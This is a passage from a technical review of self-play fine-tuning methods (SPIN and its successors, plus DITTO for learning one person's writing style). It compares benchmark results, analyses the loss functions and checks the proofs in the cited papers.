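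The paper also compares SPIN with ordinary DPO. Training the same SFT checkpoint with DPO on about 62,000 pairs ranked by GPT-4 gave an average score of 61.31. SPIN was half a point behind this after one round and ahead after two. Running DPO on those pairs after the fourth round of SPIN raised the average again. The paper reports this average as 64.05, but the six scores it lists average 64.7, so one of the figures must be wrong. TruthfulQA rose by another five points, which suggests that GPT-4's judgments contained information missing from UltraChat's answers.

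### Who wrote the winning answers

OpenAI's Turbo models wrote the winning responses, which come from UltraChat conversations, as Chen and colleagues mention in their experimental section. Yet they describe the responses as human and the whole dataset as "human-annotated."

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a dataset of about 1.5 million conversations in which no human asked any of the questions. Ding and colleagues had ChatGPT list 30 broad topics, break each into dozens of subtopics and write questions about them. It also wrote instructions for producing poems, emails and other texts, and tasks based on passages from the web. Two copies of ChatGPT then held each conversation, one playing the user and the other answering. The copy playing the user tended to start acting as the assistant,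 so Ding and colleagues gave it personalities to imitate. Afterwards they deleted overly polite messages, such as "Thank you."

In the paper's examples, the demonstrator sounds like a chatbot. One prompt asks how the economic growth of Horsham, an English town, compares with that of nearby towns. The winning answer opens with the common chatbot disclaimer that it has no access to the latest economic data. Before SPIN, the model wrote that Horsham was growing "significantly" faster, "according to the given material," though the prompt contained no material. After one round, its answer began with the demonstrator's disclaimer. After three rounds, it still began that way, but then quoted growth forecasts to one decimal place from a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The model had clearly learned to open with the disclaimer, but it is less clear whether it had learned the caution behind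 it.

In another example, the prompt gives two addresses in Bonn and asks whether they are the same place. The model answered incorrectly before training and after the first round, but correctly after the second and third, so SPIN changed more than the model's style.

The demonstrator in the SPIN experiments was ChatGPT, a much stronger model than the small learner, so the demonstration was probably the better answer in most pairs. These conditions favored SPIN, and the results are weak evidence about how it would work for a learner as good as its demonstrator. They also don't quite support the claim that a model can improve itself without help from a stronger one, because SPIN needed no new help but still learned from ChatGPT's answers. The comparison with DPO is therefore between two ways of learning from OpenAI's models, through ChatGPT's answers or through GPT-4's rankings. Still, the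 learner improved notably from reusing answers it had already been trained on.

Chen and colleagues write that SPIN's fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance of fine-tuned LLM," and suggest using a target that changes over time to get past it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a tutorial on the mathematics of alignment, likewise describes SPIN as a way to recover a "demonstration-level policy".

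Under this update rule, the model can still surpass its demonstrator by overshooting the demonstrator's answer frequencies. If restarting is the right answer for the printer, the demonstrator is right 70% of the time, and a model that overshoots to 94% "restart" is right more often. This works only when the demonstrator's most typical answers are also the best ones, which isn't the case if the printer has a paper jam.

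### Image generators

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, adapted SPIN to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability that such a model will produce a particular image is hard to compute, so the loss uses the model's errors in removing noise instead. Training pushes the new model to remove noise more accurately than its previous version did on the dataset's images, and less accurately on images the previous version generated.

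The researchers used SPIN to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the winning images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of image pairs in which people had chosen the better one. The images came from two other generators. The model's PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, rose from 21.20 to 22.00 in three rounds. Supervised fine-tuning on the same winners reached 21.45, and the researchers' own run of DPO, which also used the losing images, reached 21.89. As with text, a second round improved the model, but more passes in the first round did not.

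SPIN's images had a higher combined score from four automatic measures than the DPO model's for 70% of prompts, but that figure calls for some caution. About two thirds of SPIN's lead in the average combined score comes from a measure of visual appeal. When Yuan and colleagues tested the four measures against human choices, that measure matched them only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. PickScore matched them 74% of the time, and by that measure SPIN won for 62% of prompts. Human judgment also entered through the choice of demonstrations, since each had already won a human comparison.

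Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, use the loss that scores one item at a time, so they don't need pairs. They train a model to tell real images from those generated by a frozen copy of itself, using the log ratio of the two models' probabilities as the score. They prove that the ideal update follows the same rule as Theorem 5.4, given a suitable weight on the generated images, and say that it may "overshoot" the data when $\beta$, their name for $\lambda$, is below 1. They still used values from 0.01 to 0.1, because the log-probability of an image can run into the thousands and would otherwise saturate the logistic function. They report that this training is useful early on but doesn't converge to the data, so they ran many short rounds, each under 1% of the original training.

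The standard measure for this task, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower is better. After 24 rounds on small ImageNet images, a model's FID fell from 1.60 to 0.97. On larger images, another model's FID fell from 1.96 to 1.26 after 28 rounds. Both final scores were records, but the researchers also used FID to pick the best version of the model in every round, which makes those scores look slightly better than they should. On CIFAR-10, another image collection, continuing the original training did not improve results.

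The automatic label suits this setting better than it suits text. The demonstrations are real photographs, and the aim is to produce images that look like them. FID measures resemblance to the data, so it is right to reward resemblance. Overshooting may even help, since it makes the model avoid the blurry, improbable images it used to produce too often. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since brought the same objective back to text, for language models that write by removing noise.

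Other image and video projects differ in how readily they assume that a demonstration is better than the model's output. *RealDPO* (2025) trains a video generator with real videos as the winners and updates the reference model during training, much as SPIN does. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a more careful procedure for prompts that come with a reference image. Annotators compare the model's images with the reference and mark the worst generated image as the loser only if there is a significant discrepancy. *Self-NPO* (2025) criticizes the whole approach for relying heavily on high-quality demonstrations and says that the approach resembles plain supervised fine-tuning.

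## Why self-play fine-tuning stalls, and the proposed repairs

In Chen and colleagues' original experiments, the gain from each round of SPIN shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19, but the average score never fell. When researchers later ran SPIN as a baseline for their own methods, the model got worse after the third round in some runs. Several papers now try to explain and prevent this decline.

### What happened when others ran SPIN

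Wang and colleagues, who developed SPACE, trained Mistral-7B with SPIN for five rounds. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers and one new co-author ran SPIN again on Mistral-7B and on the Zephyr model that Chen and colleagues had started from.

Two groups that share no authors with that team also ran SPIN. *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used small Qwen and Llama models. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* reports runs on three models with five random seeds. The table shows average benchmark scores. The papers used different benchmarks, so scores can be compared only within a row.

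| Source | Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SPACE paper | Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| Wang and colleagues, triplets paper | Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| Wang and colleagues, triplets paper | Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
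| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.28 | 57.13 | 57.26 | 57.47 | 57.61 | – |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | 63.93 | 64.82 | 64.73 | 64.80 | 64.88 | – |
| *Your Self-Play Algorithm* | Qwen3-4B | 63.24 | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 | – | – |
| *Your Self-Play Algorithm* | Mistral-7B | 63.16 | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 | – | – |
| *Your Self-Play Algorithm* | Qwen3-14B | 72.91 | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 | – | – |

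The declines are all in the top three rows. The other groups found that SPIN leveled off or kept improving slowly, but one of them stopped after three rounds, which is when the declines in the first two rows begin.

The declines are also small compared with the noise. On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, Mistral-7B scored 38.29, 32.85, 40.26, 34.87 and 34.70 over the five rounds in the SPACE paper, and 39.59, 39.67, 39.52, 37.34 and 37.15 in the triplets paper. Both papers come from the same team and use the same model and 50,000 examples from the same dataset, yet their second-round scores differ by almost seven points. A gap that size on one task moves a ten-task average by 0.7, so a half-point drop in a single run is weak evidence of a real decline.

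Zephyr's average score fell by only 0.52 between the third and fifth rounds, but the model was still changing a lot. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count, rose from 14.46 to 22.88. Its score on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell from 57.74 to 53.59, and its scores on three other tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by two to three points each.

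SPIN may have been less stable in the triplets paper because each round used only fresh rollouts. Chen and colleagues kept each round's rollouts for the next round, and the SPIN runs in *Your Self-Play Algorithm* did the same. Keeping old rollouts can damp the cycles that arise when a learner trains only against its latest version.

### Three explanations

In both papers, Wang and colleagues' main explanation is that SPIN's objective vanishes as the rollouts become more like the demonstrations. Once the two responses in a pair are identical, any model is optimal for that pair, which they say makes training unstable.

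The triplets paper adds that SPIN's reward is the wrong quantity because it measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since the previous round, while what the model writes depends on the log-probability itself. Wang and colleagues found that in the second round on Zephyr, nearly half the samples had a higher reward but a lower log-probability.

The last explanation is that SPIN can make the demonstrations less likely. Its loss depends only on the difference between the change in the demonstration's log-probability and the change in the rollout's. If training lowers the demonstration's log-probability by 10 and the rollout's by 40, the margin grows by 30 and the loss goes down, but the model becomes about 22,000 times less likely to write the demonstration. Wang and colleagues observed this kind of decline on Mistral-7B in the first round, and Li and colleagues observed it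 in their fourth round.

### Does the objective really vanish?

The claim about identical responses is correct, but it doesn't explain a decline. Identical pairs have no influence on training, so if every pair were identical, training would stop.

Spreadsheet formulas are a good test because they are short enough for a model to reproduce exactly. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to writing formulas from plain-language requests. Over the rounds, the share of the model's training formulas that exactly matched the demonstration rose from 71.4% to 76.1%. About three quarters of the pairs therefore contained two identical formulas and contributed nothing, but accuracy did not collapse. On a test set from outside the training domain, it rose from 63.4% to 69.1% in four rounds and then stayed within 0.3 points of that.

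In conversation, two long answers are almost never identical, even when the learner's distribution matches the demonstrator's. Chen and colleagues' theorem says that a matched model already minimizes SPIN's loss, and a short argument shows that no other model does. Let $f$ be the score that some candidate for the next model would assign, and let $\Delta = f(x,y) - f(x,y')$ be the gap for a pair. At a match, both responses come from the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing, and the average of $\Delta$ is zero. The logistic loss $\ell$ curves upward everywhere, so Jensen's inequality gives

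$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\Delta)] \;\ge\; \ell(\mathbb{E}[\Delta]) \;=\; \ell(0) \;=\; \log 2 \approx 0.69.$$

An unchanged model has $\Delta = 0$ for every pair, so it reaches this minimum. Because the curve has no straight stretches, another candidate can reach it only if $\Delta$ is always zero, which means $f$ is the same for every response. Since probabilities must add up to one, such a candidate is identical to the current model.

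SPIN also pulls the model back toward a match about as strongly as SPACE does. For a small change away from a matched model, SPIN's loss rises by about a quarter of the variance of $f$. SPACE's loss, which classifies each response separately, rises by about a quarter of the average of $f^2$ if it uses the same score. These are nearly equal because the average of $f$ is close to zero for small changes.

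A weak training signal could still harm the model through the optimizer. Wang and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. When the model nearly matches the demonstrations, most of the remaining gradient is sampling noise, and RMSProp would scale that noise up into ordinary-sized steps. But they also trained SPACE with RMSProp, and its gradient shrinks near a match too, so the same problem could arise there.

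*Your Self-Play Algorithm* reports that the size of the gradient fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001 during SPIN training. A pair's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two responses. This weight is 0.5 when the gap is zero and approaches zero only when the gap is large. The gradient therefore probably collapsed because the model had separated the two kinds of response too widely, not because the gap had vanished.

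### Rewards, probabilities and memorized answers

The mismatch between reward and probability can occur even when training is working. In the printer example with $\lambda = 5$, one ideal round moves "restart" from 20% to 29% and "paper jam" from 50% to 40%. "Restart" has the higher reward but the lower probability because the learner has moved only partway toward matching the demonstrations. Even a perfectly matched learner would give about half the demonstrations a lower log-probability than the rollouts paired with them, since both come from the same distribution. The triplets paper has stronger evidence of a problem. The demonstrations' *average* log-probability fell below the rollouts' in the second and third rounds, whereas the two averages would be equal for a perfectly matched learner.

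The falling probability of the demonstrations is harder to dismiss, because it conflicts with SPIN's theory. *Your Self-Play Algorithm* contains a proof that, when $\lambda$ is at least 1, each ideal round satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; \Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_t),$$

where $p$ is the demonstrator and $\pi_t$ the learner after $t$ rounds. The demonstrations' average log-probability rises by exactly as much as this divergence falls. So if training worked as the proof assumes, the demonstrations would become more likely on average. They became less likely, so at least one of the assumptions failed.

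Overshooting is one possible cause. The proof doesn't cover $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Chen and colleagues mostly used. At that value, an ideal round would make the printer model say "restart" almost every time. The demonstrator says something else 30% of the time, and those answers would become so improbable that the average log-probability of a demonstration would fall by 4.6.

Self-play fine-tuning also stalls because the supply of demonstrations is limited. In the SPACE paper's experiments, the model made two passes over its data in each of five rounds, so it saw each demonstration as a winner ten times. Zephyr had also trained on the same dataset before SPIN began. A model with 7 billion parameters can learn to recognize 50,000 texts, and it can then widen the margin on every training pair without learning anything that helps with a new prompt. Li and colleagues cite research on a further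 problem. When two responses are alike, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too.

Holding some pairs back from training would help separate these causes. If the learner matches the demonstrator, no scoring function can get the expected loss on new pairs below 0.69. A training loss far below 0.69 with a held-out loss above 0.69 would point to memorization. Such overtraining also fits Zephyr's loss of knowledge better than a vanishing objective does.

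### T-SPIN adds a third response

The triplets paper's remedy is T-SPIN. Before training starts, the initial model writes one response $y_0$ to each prompt, and the program keeps these responses for every later round. With the paper's default settings, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big) + \beta\,\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

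The first term ranks the demonstration above the latest rollout $y'$. The second ranks $y'$ above the initial model's response $y_0$, much as Shaikh and colleagues rank later versions of a model above earlier ones. The second term has a weight of $\beta = 0.1$, except in the first round, when $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model and the weight is zero. The loss contains no reference model, so the reward is now the log-probability itself.

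On Zephyr, T-SPIN's average score rose in every round, from 39.75 to 43.47. Supervised fine-tuning on 200,000 examples, four times as many as T-SPIN used, gave 42.01. But Zephyr had already trained on all 200,000 before T-SPIN started, so the comparison doesn't show that T-SPIN needs only a quarter of the data. Mistral-7B is a fairer test because it had not had that training. On that model, T-SPIN reached 45.02 and supervised fine-tuning reached 44.17.

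About four fifths of T-SPIN's lead on Zephyr comes from IFEval, a test of instruction following on which Zephyr's starting score was oddly low. Zephyr is a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on conversations, yet it started at 2.76, while the original Mistral-7B scored 23.63. The test's format may not have suited Zephyr, in which case some of its later rise to 31.08 comes from learning the format.

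The paper's own experiments are evidence against the vanishing gap as the cause of SPIN's decline. When Wang and colleagues removed the third response, only the gap between demonstration and rollout remained, and it could vanish as it can in SPIN. Yet the average score dipped only once, from 39.75 to 39.45, then rose to 41.63, 41.64 and 41.79. Including the third response added 1.7 points by the end. Keeping it but restoring the reference model gave lower scores than full T-SPIN in every round.

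Removing the reference has a theoretical cost that the paper doesn't discuss. If only the first term is active, the score that minimizes the loss is the log density ratio, as before. The score is now $\log\pi_\theta$, so the ideal next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}.$$

When the learner matches the demonstrator, this ratio is 1 for every response, and the ideal next model gives every response the same probability. In the printer example, a learner that had reached the demonstrator's 70%, 20% and 10% would move to one third for each response. Adding the second term with $\beta = 0.1$ only changes these probabilities to about 39%, 35% and 27%. T-SPIN was designed for stability, but it moves the learner away from a match that SPIN would preserve.

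The experiments show no sign of this, presumably because training again stops far short of the ideal step. T-SPIN may work for the more ordinary reason that it concentrates training on the demonstrations the model is least likely to write. At the start of a round, SPIN gives every pair the same weight. T-SPIN has no reference, so it gives the most weight to pairs in which the demonstration is much less probable than the rollout, and almost none to pairs in which the demonstration is already much more probable.

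### SPACE scores each response separately

SPACE keeps the reference model but replaces the pairwise loss with one that scores each response separately, using $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$ as the reward.

This makes a large difference when both responses become less likely. If the demonstration's log-probability has fallen by 10 and the rollout's by 40, SPIN's loss with $\lambda = 0.1$ is only 0.05, so the pair has little further effect on training. SPACE's loss is 10, nearly all of it from the demonstration. In the experiments, the reward on demonstrations rose under SPACE and fell under SPIN.

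SPACE raised Mistral-7B's average from 48.42 to 50.18 in the first round and 52.43 in the fifth, with a gain in every round. About three quarters of the total came from GSM8K, IFEval and TruthfulQA. Self-play versions of two other pairwise losses, IPO and SimPO, brought no steady improvement. (SimPO's average appears to recover in the last round, but only because one benchmark jumps from 30.01 to 39.40, which may be a typing error.)

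Wang and colleagues prove that SPACE's ideal solution is the demonstrator's distribution and that a model stays there once it arrives. SPIN also has the second property, although they present it as an advantage of SPACE. A more important difference may be that SPACE has no $\lambda$, which amounts to setting it to 1. With $\lambda = 1$, an ideal round reaches the demonstrator's distribution without overshooting. Running SPIN at $\lambda = 1$ would show how much of SPACE's gain comes from this setting and how much from separate scoring.

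They also tried three rollouts per demonstration instead of one. This raised the first-round average from 50.18 to 51.25, but both versions reached 51.83 by the third round. With three rollouts, each round took about 11 hours instead of 4. Extra losing responses seem to help the model learn more from a fixed set of demonstrations in the early rounds, but not more overall.

### IRIS and rewards with limits

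*Your Self-Play Algorithm* attributes SPIN's problems to rewards that can grow without limit. Its remedy, SPIF, uses a squared-error loss to pull the rewards of demonstrations toward 0.5 and those of rollouts toward −0.5. Once a pair reaches these targets, widening the gap between its rewards increases the loss. A second, smaller penalty keeps the model close to its previous version.

Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, argue that no fixed loss suits the whole of training. Theirs has an adjustable order $\alpha$, which can be any positive number except 1:

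$$-\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\Big[e^{(\alpha-1)\,r(x,y)}\Big] + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\Big[e^{\alpha\, r(x,y')}\Big].$$

The reward $r$ is the same as in SPACE. The order $\alpha$ controls how unevenly training weights the responses. With $\alpha = 3$, a rollout whose reward is 1 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight, so training focuses on the rollouts that the model still favors. Close to $\alpha = 1$, all demonstrations get almost equal weight. For any $\alpha$, the ideal solution is the demonstrator's distribution.

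Zephyr's score rose quickly at first with $\alpha$ fixed at 2, but peaked in the third round. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, it rose in every round but reached only 41.67. Liao and colleagues therefore set $\alpha = 1 + 0.5\hat D$, limited to between 0.5 and 3, where $\hat D$ is the average reward gap between demonstrations and rollouts. This raised the score from 40.90 to 44.57 in five rounds.

Their account has two apparent inconsistencies. They say that $\hat D$ comes from the start of each round, but the model then equals its reference, so every reward is zero and $\alpha$ would be 1. Their plot shows $\alpha$ starting near 3, so the program must measure the gap differently. They also credit the rising reward on demonstrations to the loss having two separate terms. But adding the same amount to every reward changes the two terms by amounts that cancel. Like SPIN's loss, this one doesn't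 change when the rewards of all responses fall equally, so the improvement needs another explanation.

### Playing against a team of older versions

Li and colleagues' method brings back the older versions of the model, both as sources of losing responses and as references. In each round, the losing responses come from the three latest versions. The program also computes three scores for each response, one relative to each version:

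$$P_j(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_j(y\mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_j w_j\,\ell\big(a_j P_j(x,y) - P_j(x,y')\big).$$

The weight $w_j$ is larger for whichever score separates the pair less well. The factor $a_j$ is normally 1, but it rises to 6 when the demonstration is no more likely than it was under version $j$. Suppose the demonstration's score is −1 and the rollout's is −5. With a factor of 1, the margin is 4 and the loss is 0.02. Multiplying the demonstration's score by 6 lowers the margin to −1 and raises the loss to 1.31, so the model can no longer get a low loss by making both responses less likely. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the reward on demonstrations kept falling without this factor and rose above zero with it.

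The factor also hinders some changes that imitation requires. The printer demonstrator says "paper jam" 10% of the time and the learner says it 50% of the time, so the learner has to say it less often, even though it appears in the demonstrations.

On Llama 3.1-8B, the method's best average was 66.14, compared with 64.88 for SPIN. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference was only 0.15. When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen model on solutions from GSM8K's training set, SPIN raised its accuracy from 51.25% to 54.59% in four rounds, and their method raised it to 56.94%. Removing the team of older versions hurt performance more than removing either kind of weighting. With more than three versions in the team, scores drop slightly because weak early versions contribute poor comparisons.

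An earlier proposal, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024), uses old versions more simply. Its reference is a blend of the previous version and the original model, which amounts to penalizing drift from both. This limits how much a bad round can change the model, but it also keeps pulling the model back toward the original even when it has improved.

### How well the repairs hold up elsewhere

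Each of these papers reports that its own method did best, so third-party comparisons are more informative. *Your Self-Play Algorithm* compares SPIN and SPACE, both of which come from other papers. After three rounds, SPACE led on GSM8K by 0.9 points on Qwen3-4B and 0.4 on Mistral-7B. In the SPACE paper, its lead after the same number of rounds was 5.3 points. SPACE's advantage therefore seems real but much smaller than first reported, perhaps because SPIN was more stable in the later tests.

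Liao and colleagues also reran the competing methods on Zephyr. The best averages were 43.56 for T-SPIN, 42.40 for both SPACE and SPIF, and 41.17 for SPIN. Supervised fine-tuning averaged 41.99, higher than SPIN. SPIF declined after its third round in these runs, whereas the SPIF paper reported that it leveled off over six rounds.

Their SPIN results are surprisingly close to those in the triplets paper. The averages for the first four rounds are 40.08, 39.77, 41.17 and 40.77, and the GSM8K scores in those rounds are between 0.19 and 0.23 points higher than in the earlier paper. Separate training runs rarely agree this closely. Mistral-7B's scores, for example, differ more between the two papers by Wang and colleagues. Shared code, data and random seeds might explain the similarity, but runs this similar add little independent evidence that SPIN declines.

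Most of the evidence for the decline, and for the largest gains from the repairs, comes from Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023, and from UltraChat, whose answers ChatGPT wrote that year. Results on newer models are mixed. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm*, three rounds of SPIN raised the average over four benchmarks by 1.5 points on Qwen3-4B, slightly more than the 1.3 points on Mistral-7B, but by only 0.4 on Qwen3-14B. SPIF added 3.4 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.1 on Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B started well ahead of the other two models, and it may already answer many of these prompts as well as ChatGPT did in 2023. If so, a more stable loss can't help it much, because it has little left to learn from the demonstrations and many of the labels that rank them above its own answers are wrong.

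## Learning one person's writing from a few demonstrations

If an office worker wants a model that writes emails the way they do, their own draft is the standard, and a more polished draft from a strong model is worse, even though many readers may prefer it. Shaikh and colleagues designed DITTO (Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization) for this goal and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It needs fewer than ten examples of a person's writing.

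An example from their user study shows why the automatic label is safer here. GPT-4 drafted a tidy email recommending the film *Inception* to a friend. The participant discarded it and wrote about *Tenet* instead, under the subject line "WTF even happens in Tenet?" A panel of editors might well choose GPT-4's draft, but a program that labels the participant's email as better correctly reflects what this person wants to send.

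The density ratio is also closer to the right reward when the goal is to learn one person's writing. It measures resemblance to the demonstrator, which is a reasonable way to decide whether an email sounds like its supposed author, though a bad way to decide whether a model should check receipts.

The label can still be wrong. Someone writing in a second language may want a model that keeps their humor and fixes their grammar, but a model trained on their demonstrations will learn the mistakes too. Demonstrations contain facts as well as style, so a model could fit the label above just by mentioning *Tenet*.

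### How DITTO works

The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, stopping before it memorizes them.
2. Have the current model write ten responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the demonstrations above these responses, and rank these above the responses of every earlier version.
4. Draw batches of pairs from the ranking. In 70% of pairs a demonstration beats a response from the current model, in 20% a demonstration beats one from an earlier version, and in 10% a later version beats an earlier one.
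5. After ten DPO updates on these batches, return to step 2.

The reference model is the one from step 1 and, unlike SPIN's, it stays fixed throughout.

With seven demonstrations, each run of step 2 produces 70 responses. The published settings use 40 updates on batches of about 24 pairs, or roughly 960 pairs. A demonstration is the preferred text in at least 90% of these pairs, so each of the seven is preferred more than 120 times. Overfitting is therefore the main danger, and most of the design is meant to prevent it. Training takes about 15 minutes, versus 2 minutes for supervised fine-tuning alone.

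The pairs that compare two versions of the model assume that it improves every round, which is less certain than what the other pairs assume. Shaikh and colleagues say they can't guarantee this improvement, though it usually happened. In their measurements, performance fell by 3.4% in the second round before rising again, so labels favoring that version over the previous one were probably no more accurate than chance.

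### Tests with 20 authors and 16 users

The main test used emails and essays by ten students, from a collection called CMCC, and articles by ten journalists, from one called CCAT. Shaikh and colleagues trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B for each author on seven of that author's texts. GPT-4 then compared two generated texts with another text by the author and picked the more similar one.

They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting language models. Each participant wrote four demonstration emails, two for each of two tasks. The participants then compared emails from the different methods for two new tasks, without knowing which method produced each email. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won.

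| Method | 20 authors, judged by GPT-4 | 16 users, judging for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 22.7% | – |
| Mistral, examples in the prompt | 43.6% | – |
| GPT-4, no examples | 25.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the user | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| SPIN | 56.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |

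Each figure averages a method's results against all the others in its column, so 77.1% doesn't mean that DITTO beat supervised fine-tuning 77% of the time. Models that had never seen the person's writing are easy to beat, which raises the other methods' scores. DITTO's lead over supervised fine-tuning, about 12 points in the first column and 13 in the second, is more informative.

GPT-4 is a decent but imperfect judge of authorship. It correctly distinguished an author's text from another student's on the same topic 82% of the time. The user study is better evidence because the judges were the people whose taste the model was supposed to learn, but it is small and covers only email.

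Participants could start from GPT-4's drafts, and on average they changed nearly half of the text, so their demonstrations were partly corrections of GPT-4. But the losing responses came from Mistral, so the training pairs were still made automatically.

The specialized models also lost some general abilities. Some refused to write programs, with replies like "I have no idea how to write code." For one author's model, the share of programming problems solved fell from 31% to 13%. DITTO trains only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter, so a program can switch the adapter off for unrelated requests. When the general model selected which requests needed the adapter, the score returned to 31%.

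### What each part contributes

Shaikh and colleagues removed or changed one part of the method at a time and tested the results on the student authors.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 70.1% |
| No pairs between versions | 68.1% |
| No pairs with earlier versions' responses as losers | 63.6% |
| All responses sampled once, at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated each round | 45.8% |

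Removing the pairs between versions lowered the score by two points, which could be noise, since the standard error of DITTO's score in the main test on these authors was 2.3 points. The drop to 57.3% is much larger and is further evidence that fresh rollouts matter.

Updating the reference does the most damage, possibly because DPO's loss then keeps pushing the model toward the same seven texts. With DITTO's setting of $\lambda = 0.05$, a pair loses most of its influence once the gap between its two log-probabilities has widened by about 60 relative to the reference. With a fixed reference, this widening is measured from the start of training, but updating the reference resets it to zero every round. SPIN also updates its reference, but this may do less harm because its 50,000 demonstrations are much harder to memorize.

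Increasing the number of responses per demonstration from two to ten improved the win rate by 21%, and going past ten added little. Extra demonstrations helped less than a reader might expect. Three demonstrations did about 12% better than one, and seven did about 15% better. Training for more than six rounds eventually made the model worse.

### Four demonstrations or 500 judgments

One of the researchers wrote four short emails, two inviting lab mates out for ice cream and two canceling a seminar. The same person then judged 500 pairs of emails written by Mistral. DITTO trained on the four emails, and ordinary DPO trained on up to 500 of the judgments.

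When both emails in each pair came from the original Mistral, 500 judgments brought the results no closer to DITTO's. When both came from a copy already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations, the judgments helped, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. At the pace of the evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE*, 500 judgments would take about eight hours.

This is probably because people can only choose between the options they see. One demonstration invites people to get some "EYE SCREAM". If Mistral never writes anything like that, no choice between two of its emails can teach it to. Raghavendra and colleagues' math experiments showed the same weakness.

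The experiment involved one person, whose emails were unusually distinctive. Each win rate came from only 20 pairs, so a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 points. The result is probably right in direction, but the estimate that four demonstrations are worth 500 comparisons is not reliable.

### Can DITTO write better than the demonstrator?

Shaikh and colleagues say they can prove that DITTO can exceed the demonstrator's performance. Their Lemma 3.1 adapts the theorem behind D-REX. The usual objective, $\mathcal{J}(\pi)$, is the average reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

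Let $\pi^*$ be the policy that maximizes this objective and $\hat\pi$ the one that DITTO finds. According to the lemma, $\hat\pi$ is guaranteed to earn more reward than the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}_E$ if

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r] \;>\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The exact solution of the objective implies that any policy falls short of the best one by $\lambda$ times its divergence from it, so $\mathcal{J}(\pi^*) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ equals $\mathcal{J}(\hat\pi)$. Moving the terms around turns the condition into

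$$\mathcal{J}(\hat\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[r].$$

The left side is $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]$ by definition, so the condition is that the model earns more reward than the demonstrations, which is what the lemma is supposed to guarantee. The proof in the appendix is the same rearrangement. The lemma is true, but it assumes that DITTO beats the demonstrator in order to conclude it.

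Shaikh and colleagues derive a more useful special case from it. If $\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)$ is higher than the demonstrations' average reward, and the trained model is closer to $\pi^*$ than to the reference, then the model does better than the demonstrations. But the proof doesn't show that training on automatic comparisons brings the model close to $\pi^*$.

The special case also conflicts with the paper's justification for the labels, which is that the expert already maximizes expected reward. Taken literally, this means everything the expert writes gets the highest possible reward for its prompt, so $\mathcal{J}(\pi^*)$ can't exceed the demonstrations' average reward on the same prompts. Dropping the assumption would allow for improvement, but it would also remove the justification for the labels.

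The training pairs don't point beyond the demonstrator either. Consider only the pairs with current responses, and suppose each round finds the exact minimum of the loss. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) Write $p$ for the demonstrator's distribution. The implied reward equals the log density ratio, up to a constant, so training can rest only where

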